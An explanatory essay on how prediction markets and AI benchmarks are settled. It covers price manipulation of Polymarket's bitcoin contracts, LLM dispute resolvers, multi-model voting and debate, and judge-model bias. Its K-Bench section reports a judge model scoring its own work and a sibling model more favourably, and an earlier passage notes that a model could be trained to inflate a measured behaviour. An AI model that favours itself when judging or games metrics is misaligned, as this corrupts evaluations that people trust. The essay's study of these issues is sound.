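Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts require no judgment to settle. Each pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of five minutes is at or above its price at the start, and a new one opens every five minutes. The prices come from Chainlink, an oracle network that combines data from many exchanges. Several data companies each calculate an average price weighted by trading volume. Each of the network's operators takes the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median across operators.

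Traders can have a reason to move a price even when the feed reports it correctly. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period rose by about 50%. The rise was almost four times as large in the 6% of periods when the bet was still close to even and its outcome was easiest to change. About a quarter of the price change in the near-even periods, and a tenth in the others, disappeared within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news should last longer.

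Combining prices from many exchanges gives less protection than it seems to, because traders profit from price differences between exchanges and so quickly remove them. Pushing the price on Binance therefore soon affects the combined price.

Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 in two months. In some of them, Polymarket's traders had given one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end, and the late trading went against that side. The favourite lost 34% of the time in these cases, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. With a 34% chance of winning, a trader who bought 10,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 8 cents each would spend $800 and collect $3,400 on average, leaving $2,600 to cover the cost of pushing the bitcoin price. A penalty for false rulings wouldn't deter this, because the trader doesn't have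 to lie to anyone.

Hedging is the most plausible innocent explanation. A trader who has sold many contracts may buy bitcoin to offset the risk. But when the outcome is almost certain, the contract's value hardly changes with bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge. A hedger would also normally buy gradually, not in one burst at the end. The 34% may still exaggerate the effect of manipulation, because real news can also cause heavy late trading and overturn a favourite. Most of the late price change also remained ten seconds later, which is another reason the figure may be too high.

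The profit estimate is less reliable than the evidence from trading patterns. Dai and colleagues classified 821 accounts as manipulators because they had traded in at least five of the suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and roughly broke even in the rest. But selecting accounts that made money would produce a profitable group from almost any set of bets, so some of the $8.2 million is probably luck.

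Longer contracts seem to have much less of this problem. When Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts ended, the imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Over a longer period, ordinary trading usually moves the price further from its starting point, so a late push is less likely to decide the bet. If bitcoin's price moves randomly, it typically moves about 1.7 times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, which makes it roughly 40% less likely that a given push could change the outcome. That reduction seems too small to explain the whole difference. The fifteen-minute figure also comes from the months before the five-minute launch, when traders may not yet have learned to push the price this way.

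A change to the settlement price provides better evidence because it affected the same contract. A month after the study first appeared on 30 June 2026, Polymarket announced that it would stop using the price at a single instant. From 14 August, it used the average price over the last 60 seconds. A $60 push that lasts ten seconds moves that average by only $10. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and traders don't seem to have responded by spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

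Contracts on AI leaderboards can have the same weakness if they settle on the ranking at a single moment, as Kalshi's contract on the LiveBench coding ranking does. Averaging a model's score over several weeks would reduce the effect of a brief error or edit, but it would not help if someone could permanently change the leaderboard.

### What a program can check

A program can grade answers mechanically, but only for tasks with an answer it can recognise. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, RealClawBench, which recreates 281 tasks from real sessions between software developers and AI agents. It includes only tasks for which its makers could write a program to check the result. Other test makers simulate scientific data with a structure they already know, so that they can mark the analysis exactly. Both methods remove discretion from the marking,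 but test makers still choose which tasks to include.

A program can also precisely measure something slightly different from what the claim is about. Brueckner and colleagues counted how often AI models checked their own work while handling scientific requests. Claude Opus 5 did so 23.9 times per task and Gemma 4 31B 0.58 times, and models that checked more also tended to get higher marks from judges. The count is objective and takes little effort, but if a bet or a regulation depended on it, a developer could train its model to perform more checks without doing better science.

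Nor does a checking program notice errors in its answer key, such as those in FrontierMath.

### Agreement with Polymarket's voters

LLM resolvers can handle claims that no simple program can check, so researchers have tried them on disputed markets. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested five language models with web search on 259 Polymarket markets that traders had disputed and UMA's token holders had later resolved. Each model read the rules and answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

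DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max agreed in 89.19%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, GPT-4o in 78.38% and a search version of GPT-4o in 71.43%. The search version was more consistent than ordinary GPT-4o but agreed with the voters less often. It gave the same answer all three times in 86% of markets, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o.

The paper calls UMA's ruling the "ground truth", but some UMA voters had bets on the questions they decided. If the voters were wrong in 26 of the 259 markets, a model that copied all their mistakes would score 100%, and one that was always right would score 90%. DeepSeek disagreed with the voters in 27 markets, which gave it a score of 89.58%. In that case, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% (206 markets), if those 27 included none of the voters' mistakes, to nearly 100% (258 markets), if they included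 all 26.

The models may also have found the answers online. The markets had already resolved, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to search for information from before the vote ended. A model that found a later news story or the market's own page could have read the result. Even pages from before the vote ended might have shown which way the voters were leaning. A stronger test would give the models a saved copy of the web from before the vote, or ask them to rule while the dispute was still open.

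The same study tested whether language models could predict from a market's rules alone whether traders would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets had led to a dispute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%. The paper concludes that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the wording isn't decisive. But the result shows only that these models couldn't identify the troublesome wording, which may be hard to spot in advance. For example, the ambiguity of "suit" may not be apparent until a president wears something that is almost a suit.

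### Checking against a human expert

A better test compares the software with a careful person who has no bet on the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, and reported it in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 also ruled.

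A human forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions, which took 13 minutes each on average. The system had made four mistakes. It gave one false Yes and one false No, and it answered two questions that it should have cancelled because the required data didn't exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. (The estimate is slightly above 4% because they started from the assumption that every error rate was equally likely, which gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 2).)

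These questions were easier to resolve than disputed ones. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only the minority that another agent considered almost certain to be resolvable automatically. The 4.9% error rate therefore applies to questions written to be resolved automatically, and can't be compared directly with the results on Polymarket's disputes.

The Gemini agents never cancelled a question, and Bosse and colleagues explain that the agents tended to believe short extracts in search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. The agents also had trouble establishing that something had not happened. They got a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list wrong, because finding no news story about an event doesn't prove that it didn't happen. Many AI forecasts raise the same difficulty,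 since a No ruling on "a model will do X by December" requires someone to establish that no model did. That is easy with a single official leaderboard, but much harder if any laboratory could have done it.

### Three models voting or debating

Adding more models should help if they make different mistakes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, published in May 2026, tested this on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model all received the same evidence, up to ten web pages per question. The pages could be dated up to a day after the market resolved, so some may have reported Kalshi's ruling. The paper also judged accuracy against Kalshi's rulings, so it again measured agreement with Kalshi.

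The best single model was right on 82.42% of questions. Taking the majority answer of all three raised this to 82.93%, and giving more weight to confident models raised it to 83.43%. If each model had an independent 82% chance of being right, a majority would be right

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 91%

of the time. The actual gain was much smaller because the models often failed on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong too 77% of the time.

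Some of these shared mistakes, which a vote among the models can't correct, came from missing evidence. All three models wrongly answered No when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten pages mentioned him as a host. Other mistakes came from the models reading the evidence in the same way. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The evidence implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered No because no page confirmed that the bill had become law.

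In a second design, the models read each other's arguments and could change their answers. Accuracy was only 76.11%. The paper blames confident models for persuading others to abandon correct answers, but its own figures don't support that explanation. The models changed 88 of 3,567 answers during the debate, turning 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones. The net loss was two answers, so the debate had almost no effect on accuracy. The models in this design must therefore have been about six percentage points less accurate before the debate began. A difference in the prompts may be responsible, but the figures don't establish the cause.

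### When a judge model marks its own work

An AI company may use its own model to judge a test that includes its products. The company benefits if its products win, and the judge model may give higher scores to answers like its own. K-Bench provides a way to measure this bias. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the scientific AI company K-Dense, gave nine AI models 178 requests from the company's users. Three judge models then scored all the results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested.

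Comparing a judge's score for itself with its scores for others isn't enough, because the judge may really be the better model. Comparing it with what other judges gave the same work isn't enough either, because some judges are stricter than others. The K-Bench formula corrects for both:

self-preference = (own score for itself − own average for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for others)

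GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the other models 5.06 on average, a lead of 2.84 points. The other two judges gave it 8.10 and the rest 6.09, a lead of 2.01. Its self-preference is therefore

(7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 2.84 − 2.01 = +0.83

For Grok 4.5, the same calculation gives (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = +0.11, which is negligible. GPT-5.6 Sol was a much stricter judge than the others but was less strict with its own work, even though it still gave itself a lower score than its peers did.

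The 0.83 may be too low, because strict judges have less room to mark down work that everyone already scores near the bottom, and several of the nine models did very badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash an average of 1.53 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored itself only 0.21 points lower than they did, a difference of about 1.3 points.

This was enough to change the winner:

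| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 | Models averaging at least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 | 2 |
| Average of all three | 8.04 | 7.61 | 1 |

The judges didn't see the contestants' names, but Bansal and Maini's simulation suggested that hiding names may not prevent favouritism. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of the nine, while the other judges ranked Luna fourth. The experiment can't distinguish favouritism from honest disagreement, but either would benefit OpenAI if its model were the only judge.

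The last column of the table matters for any claim with a threshold. A score of 8 was supposed to mean that a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order but disagreed on whether two of them or none had reached that standard. No human scientist marked any of the work, so nobody knows which judge was closer. Switching judges would therefore change the result of a bet on whether any model reaches 8, though it often might not change the result of a bet on which model is better.

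### Who chooses the resolver

Even when a judge model has no connection to the contestants, someone must choose it, write its prompt and decide which sources it may use, and these choices affect the ruling. In the FutureSearch test, two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while an agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on about 100. One question asked whether a US government website would list certain road-safety grants between two dates. Gemini accepted the page's "last updated" date as enough evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, depending on its prompt, either looked up archived copies of the page or recognised it couldn't verify the answer.

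Someone with a stake could try several combinations of model and prompt, then present one that rules their way as a machine's neutral verdict, much as a developer can publish its best run. Naming the exact model version, prompt, sources and number of runs before betting starts prevents this. A trader could still publish a misleading web page for the resolver to find, which is a danger if the resolver accepts search extracts without checking them.

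A safeguard can also let traders' money influence the decision again. UMA has a bot that proposes answers for about half a cent each. According to the May 2026 study, it compares its answers with Polymarket's current prices to catch mistakes. Prices are usually a good guide to obvious outcomes, but in a dispute they partly reflect how traders expect the voters to rule, and a wealthy trader may be able to move them.

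### Which questions go back to people

A platform can let software settle the easy questions and send the rest to people. To find signs that distinguish the two, the May 2026 study recorded the three models' average confidence and whether they agreed. The table gives the share of majority answers that were correct in each group.

| | Average confidence in the top half | Average confidence in the bottom half |
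|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed | 97.9% of 563 questions | 75.4% of 415 questions |
| The models split two to one | 56.5% of 46 questions | 58.2% of 165 questions |

If the platform accepts only confident, unanimous answers, the software settles 47% of questions with 97.87% accuracy. Accepting every unanimous answer raises the share to 82% but lowers the accuracy to 88.34%. When the models disagree, their majority answer is not much better than a coin toss, however confident they are. The confidence threshold was chosen using the same questions used to measure accuracy, so the rule may do somewhat worse on new ones.

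Under the stricter rule, software would settle about 4,700 of 10,000 similar questions and get about 100 of them wrong. People would have to resolve the other 5,300, which would take about 1,140 hours at FutureSearch's average of 13 minutes each, compared with 2,170 hours for all 10,000. The 100 wrong payouts would still be a serious problem without a way to appeal.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. With weighted voting, the three models were right on 93% of questions about sports, 66% about cryptocurrency and 58% about companies. Chainlink's research group found a similar pattern in an earlier test, with 99.7% accuracy on sports and about 84% on politics. There is very little evidence on claims about AI. The May 2026 study had only ten questions on science and technology, and the models got six right.

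Software is best suited to claims that depend on one published number or on an answer a program can check, provided nobody with a stake can easily influence the number. Language models can handle many routine questions with clear criteria and well-reported outcomes. People will still settle most disputes over whether a test harness was fair, whether a proof has a serious gap or what an ambiguous rule meant, and these are the rulings that a stake in the result is most likely to affect.

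All three models agreed on the wrong answer about Medicaid, so some questions need a person even when the models are unanimous. Traders should therefore be able to challenge automatic rulings too, and someone with no bet should decide the challenge.
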